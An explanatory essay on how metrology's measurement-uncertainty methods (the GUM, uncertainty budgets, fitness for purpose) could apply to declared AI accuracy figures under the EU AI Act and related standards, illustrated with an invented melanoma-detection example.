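# Measurement Uncertainty and Fitness for Purpose as a Model for Reporting AI Accuracy in Conformity Assessment

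## How metrology reports a measured value

Metrology is the science of measurement. It covers the units, reference standards and methods of calculation that allow a laboratory in one country to rely on a figure from a laboratory in another. A metrologist who reports a measured value also reports its uncertainty, because people usually use the value to make a decision. Conformity assessment determines whether a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements, often by comparing one measured value with one limit. For example, an inspector might compare the concentration of mercury in a waste water sample with the maximum the rules allow. If the two are close, the reliability of the inspector's decision depends on how well the inspector understands the uncertainty.

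Developers of AI systems mostly report accuracy as a bare percentage, such as 93% of cases correct. This mattered mainly to researchers and customers until legislators began to require accuracy by law, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. A provider that must show it meets such a requirement has to say how good its percentage is as evidence. Metrologists have had an agreed way of doing this for weights, lengths and chemical concentrations since the 1990s. Whether their method carries over to AI is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing the method.

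### Measurand, error and uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity to be measured, together with the conditions that define it. The core text of the method is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. It gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. If the bar's length is needed to the nearest micrometre, the temperature and air pressure must be specified, since changes in room temperature can alter the length by more than a micrometre. If the length is needed only to the nearest millimetre, these conditions don't have to be specified.

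The error of a measurement is the measured value minus the true value, which is the value the measurand actually has. Nobody has independent access to the true value, so nobody can know the error exactly. Uncertainty, by contrast, describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what one knows after measuring. A result can happen to have a very small error and still have a large uncertainty, because the person who obtained it cannot tell that the error is small.

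Measurement errors come from random and systematic effects. Random effects make repeated readings scatter, and averaging many readings reduces their influence. Systematic effects push every reading in the same direction. For example, a balance may read 0.3 mg too high at every weighing. A metrologist who knows of a systematic effect corrects for it and includes the uncertainty of the correction in the stated uncertainty. An unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error but, according to JCGM, cannot be included in the stated uncertainty. The same text lists ten common sources of uncertainty, including an incomplete definition of the measurand, inexact reference standards, and an unrepresentative sample.

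The definition of measurement uncertainty is not quite settled. JCGM is preparing a fourth edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, and one of its working groups proposed defining measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's value that remains after measuring. The existing definition describes it as a numerical parameter. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured the change, and half also wanted more justification for it. The vocabulary group kept the old definition in its latest draft.

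### The GUM and its history

The method is named after its founding document, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, asked its bureau in France to address the lack of international consensus on how to express uncertainty. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. Experts from 11 national laboratories drafted a short recommendation in 1980, the committee approved it the next year, and a working group under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expanded it into the full guide. The 2008 text is the 1995 edition with minor corrections.

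The 1980 recommendation settled how to combine different kinds of uncertainty. Metrologists had usually kept "random" and "systematic" uncertainties separate. The experts proposed expressing every component as a standard deviation, whatever its source, and combining them all by the same rule.

The GUM has since grown into a suite of documents, whose newest part, ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), is a collection of worked examples. Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Most Common Needs for Training on Measurement Uncertainty*, report that more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories must comply with the GUM when they state an uncertainty on a certificate. The 65,000 accredited testing laboratories must evaluate their uncertainty or at least estimate it, and accreditation bodies also recognise alternatives to the GUM in their guidance.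 A body that checks AI systems would presumably be more like a testing laboratory than a calibration laboratory, so the looser requirement for testing laboratories is probably the better comparison.

### The method step by step

The analyst first writes down a measurement model, an equation that connects the measurand Y to the input quantities that determine it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

For instance, one can find the electrical power a resistor dissipates by measuring the voltage V and the resistance R and calculating P = V²/R. The model has to include every quantity that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty, including corrections. If resistance changes with temperature and the temperature is uncertain, the equation has to include temperature.

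Each input then needs an estimate and a standard uncertainty u, which is the estimate's uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. There are two ways to determine the standard uncertainty.

In a Type A evaluation, the analyst takes n independent readings of the same quantity, uses their average as the estimate, and divides their standard deviation s by √n to get the standard uncertainty of the average. In JCGM's example, 20 temperature readings have an average of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the average is 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C.

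A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook, earlier data, or experience. The analyst converts this information into a standard deviation. If a certificate gives an uncertainty as a multiple of the standard deviation, the analyst divides by the multiple. If a source gives only limits, and no reason to think some values between them are more likely than others, the analyst assumes a rectangular distribution, in which all those values are equally probable, and divides half the distance between the limits by √3. So a temperature known only to lie between 96 °C and 104 °C has a standard uncertainty of 4/√3, or about 2.3 °C. If there is reason to think values near the middle are more likely, a triangular distribution may be more appropriate, which reduces the standard uncertainty to about 1.6 °C.

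A Type B evaluation based on well-founded judgement can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on a short series of readings, because a standard deviation from only ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%. But a Type B figure is no more reliable than the information behind it, and JCGM asks for quantitative data wherever possible.

The next step combines the components. When the inputs are independent of one another, the propagation formula is

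u(y)² = (∂f/∂x₁)² · u(x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² · u(x₂)² + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)² · u(xₙ)²

where y is the result and each derivative shows how strongly the result responds to a small change in one input. In the resistor example the voltage enters as a square, so a relative uncertainty of 1% in the voltage produces 2% in the power. Inputs that vary together need extra terms. The formula also treats the model as a straight line near the estimates, and where that is a poor approximation the GUM suite offers a simulation instead: a computer draws many random values for the inputs and looks at the spread of the results.

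Finally, the analyst multiplies the combined standard uncertainty u by a coverage factor k to obtain the expanded uncertainty, U = k · u, and reports the result as y ± U. The factor is usually between 2 and 3, and NIST, the United States' standards institute, calls k = 2 the conventional choice. If the possible values of the measurand follow a normal distribution, k = 2 gives an interval that contains the true value with a probability of about 95%, but this figure is only as reliable as the assumption about the distribution. The report must state k so that the next user can divide U by k to recover u.

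### A weighing

Suppose a technician puts a small object on a laboratory balance and reads 20.0013 g. Three things limit how well she knows its mass. Earlier repeated weighings of a similar object had a standard deviation of 0.1 mg (the balance's repeatability). The balance's calibration certificate gives an expanded uncertainty of U = 0.4 mg with a coverage factor of k = 2. The display shows steps of 0.1 mg, so the unrounded value could be up to 0.05 mg above or below the reading.

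In this model, the mass equals the reading plus a calibration correction and a rounding correction. Both corrections are estimated as zero, each with an uncertainty. Because the model is a sum, every derivative in the propagation formula is 1, and the variances (the squares of the standard uncertainties) add. Metrologists set this out in an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each and how they combine.

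| Source | What the technician knows | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Standard deviation 0.1 mg, one reading | Type A | 0.100 mg | 19.7% |
| Calibration | U = 0.4 mg at k = 2 | Type B | 0.4/2 = 0.200 mg | 78.7% |
| Resolution | Within ±0.05 mg, rectangular | Type B | 0.05/√3 = 0.029 mg | 1.6% |
| Combined | √(0.100² + 0.200² + 0.029²) | | about 0.23 mg | 100% |

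Doubling the unrounded standard uncertainty gives an expanded uncertainty, U, of about 0.45 mg. The technician reports a mass of 20.0013 g with U = 0.45 mg at k = 2.

Some of the rounding in the third row may already be included in the first, because rounding contributes to the scatter of repeated readings. The GUM warns against counting a component twice, but removing the third row here only lowers U from 0.451 mg to 0.447 mg.

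If the technician weighed the object a hundred times and reported the average, the repeatability component would shrink from 0.1 mg to 0.01 mg, but U would fall only to about 0.40 mg. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration, and more weighings on the same balance would not reduce it.

### Coverage intervals and confidence intervals

The range from 0.45 mg below the reading to 0.45 mg above it is a coverage interval, meaning it contains the true value with a stated probability, given the information available. It looks like the confidence interval of ordinary statistics, and people often use the two names interchangeably. For example, *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes the k = 2 interval as a 95% confidence interval. JCGM advises against this in its vocabulary, but its own older usage added to the confusion, since the GUM calls the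 coverage probability the "level of confidence".

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if repeated on many fresh samples, would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time. The percentage describes the procedure, so a frequentist statistician will say of any single interval only that it does or doesn't contain the true value. The probability in a coverage interval, by contrast, applies to the true value itself. It expresses what somebody is entitled to believe on the evidence, which may include a certificate or an expert's judgement as well as the readings.

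A confidence interval and a coverage interval can give the same numbers, particularly when all the uncertainty comes from repeated readings. They differ in cases like the weighing example. Suppose the balance reads 0.3 mg heavy, which is well within what its certificate allows. A hundred readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 mg either side of their average. That interval is valid for the balance's long-run average reading, but the true mass is 0.3 mg lower, so confidence intervals from repeated runs on the same balance would almost always miss it. The coverage interval also accounts for the error the certificate allows, so it extends about 0.40 mg either side of the average and contains the true mass.

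Not all metrologists welcome coverage intervals. Kacker (2016), in *Removing divergence of JCGM documents*, objected that the GUM's achievement had been to separate uncertainty from the unknowable true value, and that JCGM's later supplements reconnected them through degrees of belief. The objection hardly affects the arithmetic of the weighing, but it does affect what a person may claim when quoting "95%".

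### Traceability, calibration and fitness for purpose

The certificate in the example comes from a calibration, which JCGM defines as a two-step operation. The first step is to compare the instrument's readings with the known values of measurement standards, taking the uncertainties into account. The second is to use that comparison to convert later readings into results. For a balance, this means placing weights of known mass on the pan and working out the correction for each reading.

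Those weights need calibrating against better weights, and so on up to a national standard and the definition of the kilogram. A result is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of such calibrations, each with its own uncertainty, links it to a reference. Traceability lets two laboratories with no prior contact compare their results. But according to a note in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, a traceable result may still have too large an uncertainty for its purpose, or contain a mistake.

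Whether a result is good enough depends on fitness for purpose, the degree to which a method's results allow correct decisions for a stated use. IUPAC's *fitness for purpose*, an entry in the chemists' international terminology, applies the term more broadly to any product, process or service that can serve a defined purpose under specific conditions. Analytical chemists have done the most to turn the idea into a routine. Eurachem, a European network for quality in chemical analysis, first issued its guide *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* in 1998, and Eurachem's *Guides* lists a third edition from 2025. The guide mainly covers validation, the studies by which a laboratory finds out how a method performs and judges whether it suits the intended use.

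According to Eurachem's *Setting Target Measurement Uncertainty* (2018), results are fit for purpose only if the uncertainty reported with them is correct and small enough for the intended use. The target uncertainty is the largest uncertainty acceptable for a stated use of the result, and it is set before measuring. Sometimes a regulator or client supplies it. *Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (Bettencourt da Silva and Williams, 2015) is a guide for laboratories that have to determine it themselves.

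In the balance example, the single reading is fit for purpose if the object's intended use can tolerate an expanded uncertainty of 0.5 mg. If the use can tolerate only 0.3 mg, neither the single reading nor the average of a thousand readings is fit, because the calibration alone contributes 0.4 mg. The technician would need a better calibration or a different balance. A result that meets its uncertainty target may still fall close to a legal limit, and metrologists handle that case with further tools such as guard bands and conformance probability.

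### What an AI accuracy figure is

To calculate an AI system's accuracy, a tester runs the system on a test set, counts the correct outputs, and divides by the number of cases. Each case has a reference label, which is the answer against which the system's output is scored. The tester takes no instrument reading, and the test set has no calibration certificate.

This need not put the figure outside metrology. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement broadly enough to include computational processes and virtual objects. The same description requires a comparison with a measurement standard at some point, and it is much less clear what would serve as that standard for an AI system. JCGM's group on the GUM has only begun to look into such matters. It held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and the conclusions in JCGM's minutes included that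 metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology and that uncertainty is relevant to classification by AI.

An invented example makes the comparison concrete. A company sells software that examines photographs of skin lesions and flags those that it classifies as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The company's test set contains 400 photographs with the reference label "melanoma". The software flags 372 of them and misses 28. Its sensitivity, the share of true positive cases that a system detects, is therefore 372/400, or 0.93. Suppose further that the software must have a sensitivity of at least 0.90. (Sensitivity takes no account of false alarms. Software that flagged every photograph would score a perfect 1, so a real assessment would need a second figure for harmless lesions.)

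Under the GUM, "0.93" is incomplete, just as "20.0013 g" would be without a statement of its uncertainty. That uncertainty is harder to evaluate for the software than it was for the balance. Repeating the measurement may not help: if the software always gives the same output for the same photograph, it will find the same 372 melanomas on every run. This agreement between runs does not show how the software would do on 400 other melanomas, or whether all 400 labels were right. The measurand is also unclear, since 0.93 might describe only these photographs, or the patients whom the software will examine once it is on sale. The software found twelve more melanomas than the 360 it needed to meet the requirement of 0.90.

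## What regulators ask of a reported accuracy figure

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum figure like the sensitivity of 0.90 required in the melanoma example. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and tell their customers what that level is, but the Act does not require them to state how uncertain the figure is. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their standard on accuracy is at an early stage.

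### Article 15 and its mention of metrology

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU product-safety law. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect a melanoma detector to be high-risk, presumably because it is a medical device.

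Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". A good result on one test before sale is therefore not enough. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

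The second paragraph of the article requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". It gives providers no task. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links the Commission's task to the EU's directives on legal metrology, one of which covers weighing instruments. The recital also encourages the Commission to work with international partners on measurement indicators for AI. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still thought it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks.

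None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the melanoma company starts selling in 2027 and doesn't change the design, its 0.93 might never be assessed under the AI Act.

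### What the provider has to write down

A provider reports accuracy in two places. One is the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (such as a dermatology clinic). According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and validated the system against, and that "can be expected". They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people.

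The other is the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. On accuracy, these include:

- the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed
- the overall expected level of accuracy in relation to the system's intended purpose
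- the degrees of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used
- a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system

Neither article nor the annex mentions uncertainty, confidence intervals or a minimum number of test cases, and the Digital Omnibus did not add them. As written, these provisions would let the company declare "sensitivity 0.93" whether its software had found 372 of 400 melanomas or 93 of 100.

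The text can arguably be read as requiring a statement of uncertainty. A level of accuracy that "can be expected" is a prediction about future patients, and a prediction is arguably incomplete without some indication of its reliability. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "complete" and "correct". Under the amended Article 11, the documentation must also give authorities what they need to assess compliance, and a figure close to a limit is hard to assess if nobody has evaluated its uncertainty. But the legislators listed the contents of the documentation in some detail, including the signatures on the test reports, and left uncertainty out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no guidelines or case law on what level of accuracy is appropriate, so a provider cannot yet know which reading an authority would accept.

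The same wording does help settle what the measurand is in the melanoma example. The Act refers to expected accuracy in relation to the intended purpose, so the measurand should be performance on future patients, and the result on the 400 photographs is only evidence about that performance.

Leaving out the uncertainty is more serious for group figures. Suppose 40 of the 400 melanomas belong to patients with dark skin, and the software finds 37 of them. The sensitivity for this group is 0.925, close to the overall 0.93. If the software had missed two more, the group's sensitivity would be 0.875, well under the requirement, while the overall figure would only fall to 0.925. A deployer who sees only 0.93 and 0.925 cannot tell that the second figure is much less reliable.

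The European Commission could change this without a new law. Under *Article 11*, it may amend Annex IV where technical progress makes that necessary for the documentation to contain everything an assessor needs. It must also design a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess conformity, have to accept that form. A field on it for the number of test cases or for an interval could matter quite a lot, since many makers of medical software are small.

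### Who checks the figure

For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own work. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III area except biometrics. The provider chooses the metric and the test set, decides what level of accuracy is appropriate, and concludes that the system has reached it. Authorities can examine the documentation once the system is on the market.

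Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, have stricter rules. According to VDE, a German electrotechnical association, their providers can use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must involve a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

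For products, the assessment under product law includes the one under the AI Act. The melanoma company would follow the procedure in the EU's medical device rules, and that procedure would also cover the AI Act's requirements, including accuracy. The Digital Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess such products assess the AI requirements too under certain conditions, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

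The accuracy duty could also narrow for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas, including those of Article 15.

A notified body provides a useful independent review of the documentation, but the Act gives it no decision rule, meaning a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when declaring a pass or a fail. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to have such a rule when they make those declarations. Without one, two competent notified bodies could compare 372 correct out of 400 with a threshold of 0.90 and reach different conclusions without either breaking the Act.

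### "Accuracy" and "statistical accuracy"

The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for detailed standards in ten areas, including accuracy. The current version of the request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform "the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it calls one of several possible metrics.

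Statistical accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why it can be a poor guide, using the example of a skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy". If two people in a thousand have melanoma, software that never flags anyone is also right 99.8% of the time, even though its sensitivity is zero. A provider who reported only statistical accuracy could therefore make a useless product look good to a careless reader, which the Commission's broad definition is meant to prevent.

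The word "statistical" could mislead here, because the Commission uses it to distinguish one metric from the wider idea of doing the job well. This has no bearing on whether a provider should report statistical uncertainty. The melanoma company's sensitivity of 0.93 is not "statistical accuracy" in the Commission's sense, but it is a proportion from 400 cases and would probably have been different with another 400.

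The broad definition also gives a metrologist more to do, because a capability is not itself a measurable quantity. The provider first has to pick metrics to represent it, a choice Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard as partly a value judgement. Under the request, the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels. The word "reliably" is the closest the Commission comes to asking for measurement uncertainty. Where justified, the standards should also contain metrics and tools for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system "against suitably defined levels".

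### The European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request. Providers do not have to use it, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity. A harmonised standard that required an uncertainty statement would therefore have considerable force, even though the Act does not mention one.

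CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish all ten areas by 31 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, they adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard for quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A quality management standard mainly governs how a company organises its work. It can help ensure that somebody plans, records and signs the melanoma test, but not that the test's 400 cases are enough.

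The accuracy standard has had a less orderly history. In April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected accuracy and robustness to share one document, prEN 18229-2 (the prefix "pr" marks a draft). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed that number for a draft on transparency. Two new drafts, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, have apparently replaced the shared one. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute's project register entry for Part 4, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for Part 5. Experts may well be reusing text from the earlier draft, so the work probably began before that date.

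| Document | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |
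| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance in classification and other tasks | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods for assessing robustness | Draft for comment, December 2025 |

According to the abstract in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the EU-funded standards programme StandICT.eu, the new accuracy draft will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". It is therefore unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for melanoma software, for example. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the Act covers so many techniques and uses that it is hard to derive general criteria that are also useful. It proposes settling common principles at the general level.

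A rule on reporting uncertainty would suit that general level rather well. The right sensitivity for a melanoma detector has little to do with the right error rate for software that sorts job applications, but both providers can state how many cases they tested and how they calculated an uncertainty interval. Of the drafts in the table, prEN 18281 on computer vision is closest to the melanoma software's task.

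### The international standards

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, write AI standards through a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on these where they are compatible with the Act, so the European standards could include the same statistical practices.

The main international document on classification performance is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022. It defines metrics and describes tests of statistical significance, which help a developer judge whether one classifier really outperforms another. Stating the uncertainty of a single system's result is a different task, and a provider needs that uncertainty when it compares 0.93 with 0.90. The committee is now revising the document as a full standard, with a new title that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation.

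The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), circulated in December 2025, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning their ability to maintain performance when conditions change. One method is to measure performance under expected conditions, measure it again under unexpected ones, and calculate the drop. The assessor must set a threshold for the drop beforehand, based on the task and its context, and the justification must be documented. If the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect.

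Setting the limit before measuring is sound practice, and metrologists do the same with target uncertainty. But the draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and leaves no margin for error. Suppose the melanoma company sets a threshold of 0.05 and then darkens its 400 photographs to imitate poor lighting. The software finds 356 melanomas instead of 372, so its sensitivity falls from 0.93 to 0.89. This drop of 0.04 is below the threshold, so the software passes.

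How reliable that pass is depends on the results for individual photographs. Suppose the software found 24 melanomas only in the original versions and 8 only in the darkened ones. The usual formula for paired proportions gives the drop a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.07. The results are quite compatible with a drop larger than the threshold, but the software still passes under the draft's rule.

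The draft mentions confidence intervals once, in an example about bootstrap resampling. A developer draws many datasets at random from the original one, retrains the model on each, and looks at how much performance varies between the retrained models. The interval describes how sensitive training is to its data, but a provider selling one finished model still needs the uncertainty of that model's own test result. Another method in the draft estimates the probability that a network will violate a robustness requirement, and the assessor compares this estimate with a critical probability chosen in advance. This is closer to a statistical test, but the draft does not specify how sure the assessor must be that the true probability is below the critical one.

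### The American comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long been more specific. In its 2007 guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, it recommends that companies report sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears) with two-sided 95% confidence intervals. It also recommends giving the results as fractions as well as percentages, so that readers can see how many cases each percentage is based on. For the melanoma software, this would mean reporting 372/400, or 93.0%, with an interval from about 90% to 95%.

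In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices that also recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients, similar to the accuracy by group that Annex IV requires. FDA guidance is a recommendation, and a company may justify another approach, but a manufacturer that wants to sell its device in the United States has a practical reason to follow it. A company that sells the same software in the United States and Europe may well have calculated an interval for the FDA that the AI Act does not require it to show a European clinic.

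The interval reflects only the chance involved in which melanomas ended up among the 400. It doesn't account for errors in the 400 labels. If the labels come from something other than an accepted reference standard, the FDA's 2007 guidance recommends that the company report the result as "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity.

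## The case for treating AI accuracy as a measured quantity

The melanoma software's 0.93 might be off because of sampling or wrong labels, or because the software does better or worse at the hospitals that buy it than at those that supplied the photographs. Metrologists would enter all three in an uncertainty budget, and some metrologists and AI researchers think testers of AI systems should do something similar.

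### Who wants metrology applied to AI

Some support comes from national metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, an undated position paper from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, lists measurement uncertainty first among the AI problems that metrology can address. The laboratory wants a reliable, quantitative statement of uncertainty with AI systems' predictions and decisions. It also proposes that metrology institutes supply standard datasets, including benchmark datasets made from calibrated measurements, which companies could use to test their products.

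Most of this concerns the uncertainty of a single output, such as how likely a particular lesion is to be melanoma, rather than the uncertainty of a declared accuracy figure. The National Physical Laboratory does offer to help test and validate AI systems, but it thinks ongoing conformity assessment of AI is probably outside metrology institutes' remit and would leave it to regulators or specialised organisations. This would resemble existing practice, in which a metrology institute calibrates a laboratory's reference weights and the laboratory does its own weighing.

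*Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025), from the Swiss metrology institute METAS, deals with AI that people use to make measurements. Zeuner and Couvreur think a result produced with AI's help should be as good as one from a classical instrument alone. Buyers normally assume that a product will keep the properties its maker promised. They say this assumption fails for AI, which can change its behaviour soon after it goes into service, so somebody has to control the equivalent of an instrument's bias and drift. Their proposed conformity test, still under development in September 2025, has 15 steps, covering the operating environment, the software's behaviour and the user's competence at each of five stages in the product's life. The properties it is meant to protect include fairness, privacy and accountability, which have no agreed units, so the test is some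 way from an uncertainty budget.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, come closer to describing one. They write that metrology provides the foundations for estimates of uncertainty that combine several random and systematic errors. Five of them work at the National Physical Laboratory. But this point is a small part of the paper. Their main argument is that benchmarks miss the effects that appear only when people use AI in their work and lives. They want field tests with hundreds or thousands of participants, and would presumably still find a benchmark score rather uninformative even if it came with an excellent uncertainty statement.

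The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, states that current ways of assessing AI risks generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It predicts that better metrology will make comparisons between systems more reliable and reduce the need for large safety margins. It concerns the risks of general-purpose AI, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but the point about margins also applies to the melanoma software. A regulator who cannot tell how reliable 0.93 is may have to demand a higher figure to be safe.

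Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, is the most ambitious. He compares AI evaluation to a "wild-west" whose results nobody can compare, and outlines a formal theory to replace it. The theory would use metrology mainly for hardware, where quantities like power and temperature already have units. For behaviour, it would rely more on psychometrics, the statistical methods psychologists developed for traits they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. The software's "diagnostic ability" would be such a trait, inferred from more direct observations like the share of melanomas it finds.

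None of these papers sets out a full procedure for declaring an accuracy figure. The template below is a reconstruction that combines their proposals with the GUM's method. A tester would treat the accuracy figure as the technician treated the reading on her balance.

### Why existing rules leave room for it

Existing standards for conformity assessment do not rule out treating AI accuracy as a measured quantity. ISO 10576, published as ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), gives guidelines for checking whether a quantifiable characteristic meets a limit. It does not restrict what kind of object or which quantifiable characteristic an inspector may assess. It also counts sampling as a source of uncertainty, which matters a great deal for AI because a test set is nearly always a sample from a larger population.

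ISO gives the example of a shipment of apples, of which less than 0.2% by mass may have pests. An inspector who cuts open some of the apples estimates a share from a sample, much as a tester does with 400 melanomas. ISO notes that the share by mass will usually differ from the share by number, because apples differ in size. Sensitivity can likewise mean the share of melanomas the software finds or the share of melanoma patients it identifies, and the two can differ because some patients have more than one melanoma.

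An even closer comparison is the grocery scale in JCGM 106, JCGM's guide on conformity assessment. The scale must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g when an inspector puts a standard 1 kg weight on it. The scale is itself a measuring instrument, and the inspector tests it with an input of known value, just as a tester uses labelled photographs to test the melanoma software. However, a scale that is right at 1 kg will be nearly right at 1.01 kg, whereas software that recognises one melanoma may miss another that looks much the same to a dermatologist. The tester therefore needs hundreds of photographs, while the inspector might need only a few weights.

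Under ISO's conditions, the entity and the characteristic should be clear and unambiguous, the test procedure should be standardised or validated, and the tester must be able to quantify the uncertainty by the principles of the GUM. AI systems are eligible under the wide scope, but a provider must still demonstrate that a particular accuracy figure meets these conditions.

### An uncertainty budget for the melanoma software

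Let the measurand be the software's sensitivity for future patients at the hospitals that will use it. The measurement model is a sum, as it was for the weighing:

sensitivity = observed share + sampling correction + label correction + hospital correction

Suppose the tester has corrected for every known systematic effect, as JCGM requires. Each remaining correction then has an estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty. The sampling component depends on the number of cases, the label component on how often the labels are wrong, and the hospital component on how much performance varies between sites. The budget below takes the values of these three components as given.

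| Source | Standard uncertainty | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 400 melanomas | 0.0128 | 0.000164 | 41.3% |
| Reference labels | 0.008 | 0.000064 | 16.1% |
| Differences between hospitals | 0.013 | 0.000169 | 42.6% |
| Combined | about 0.020 | 0.000397 | 100% |

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty U is about 0.040, and the company would report a sensitivity of 0.93 ± 0.04. The coverage interval runs from 0.89 to 0.97, so it includes values below the required 0.90.

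With an error bar for sampling error alone, the result would be 0.93 ± 0.026, or about 0.904 to 0.956. (Other formulas put the lower end a little closer to 0.90.) A reader who saw only this interval would think the software had narrowly met the requirement. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the labels are perfect and the hospitals are all alike.

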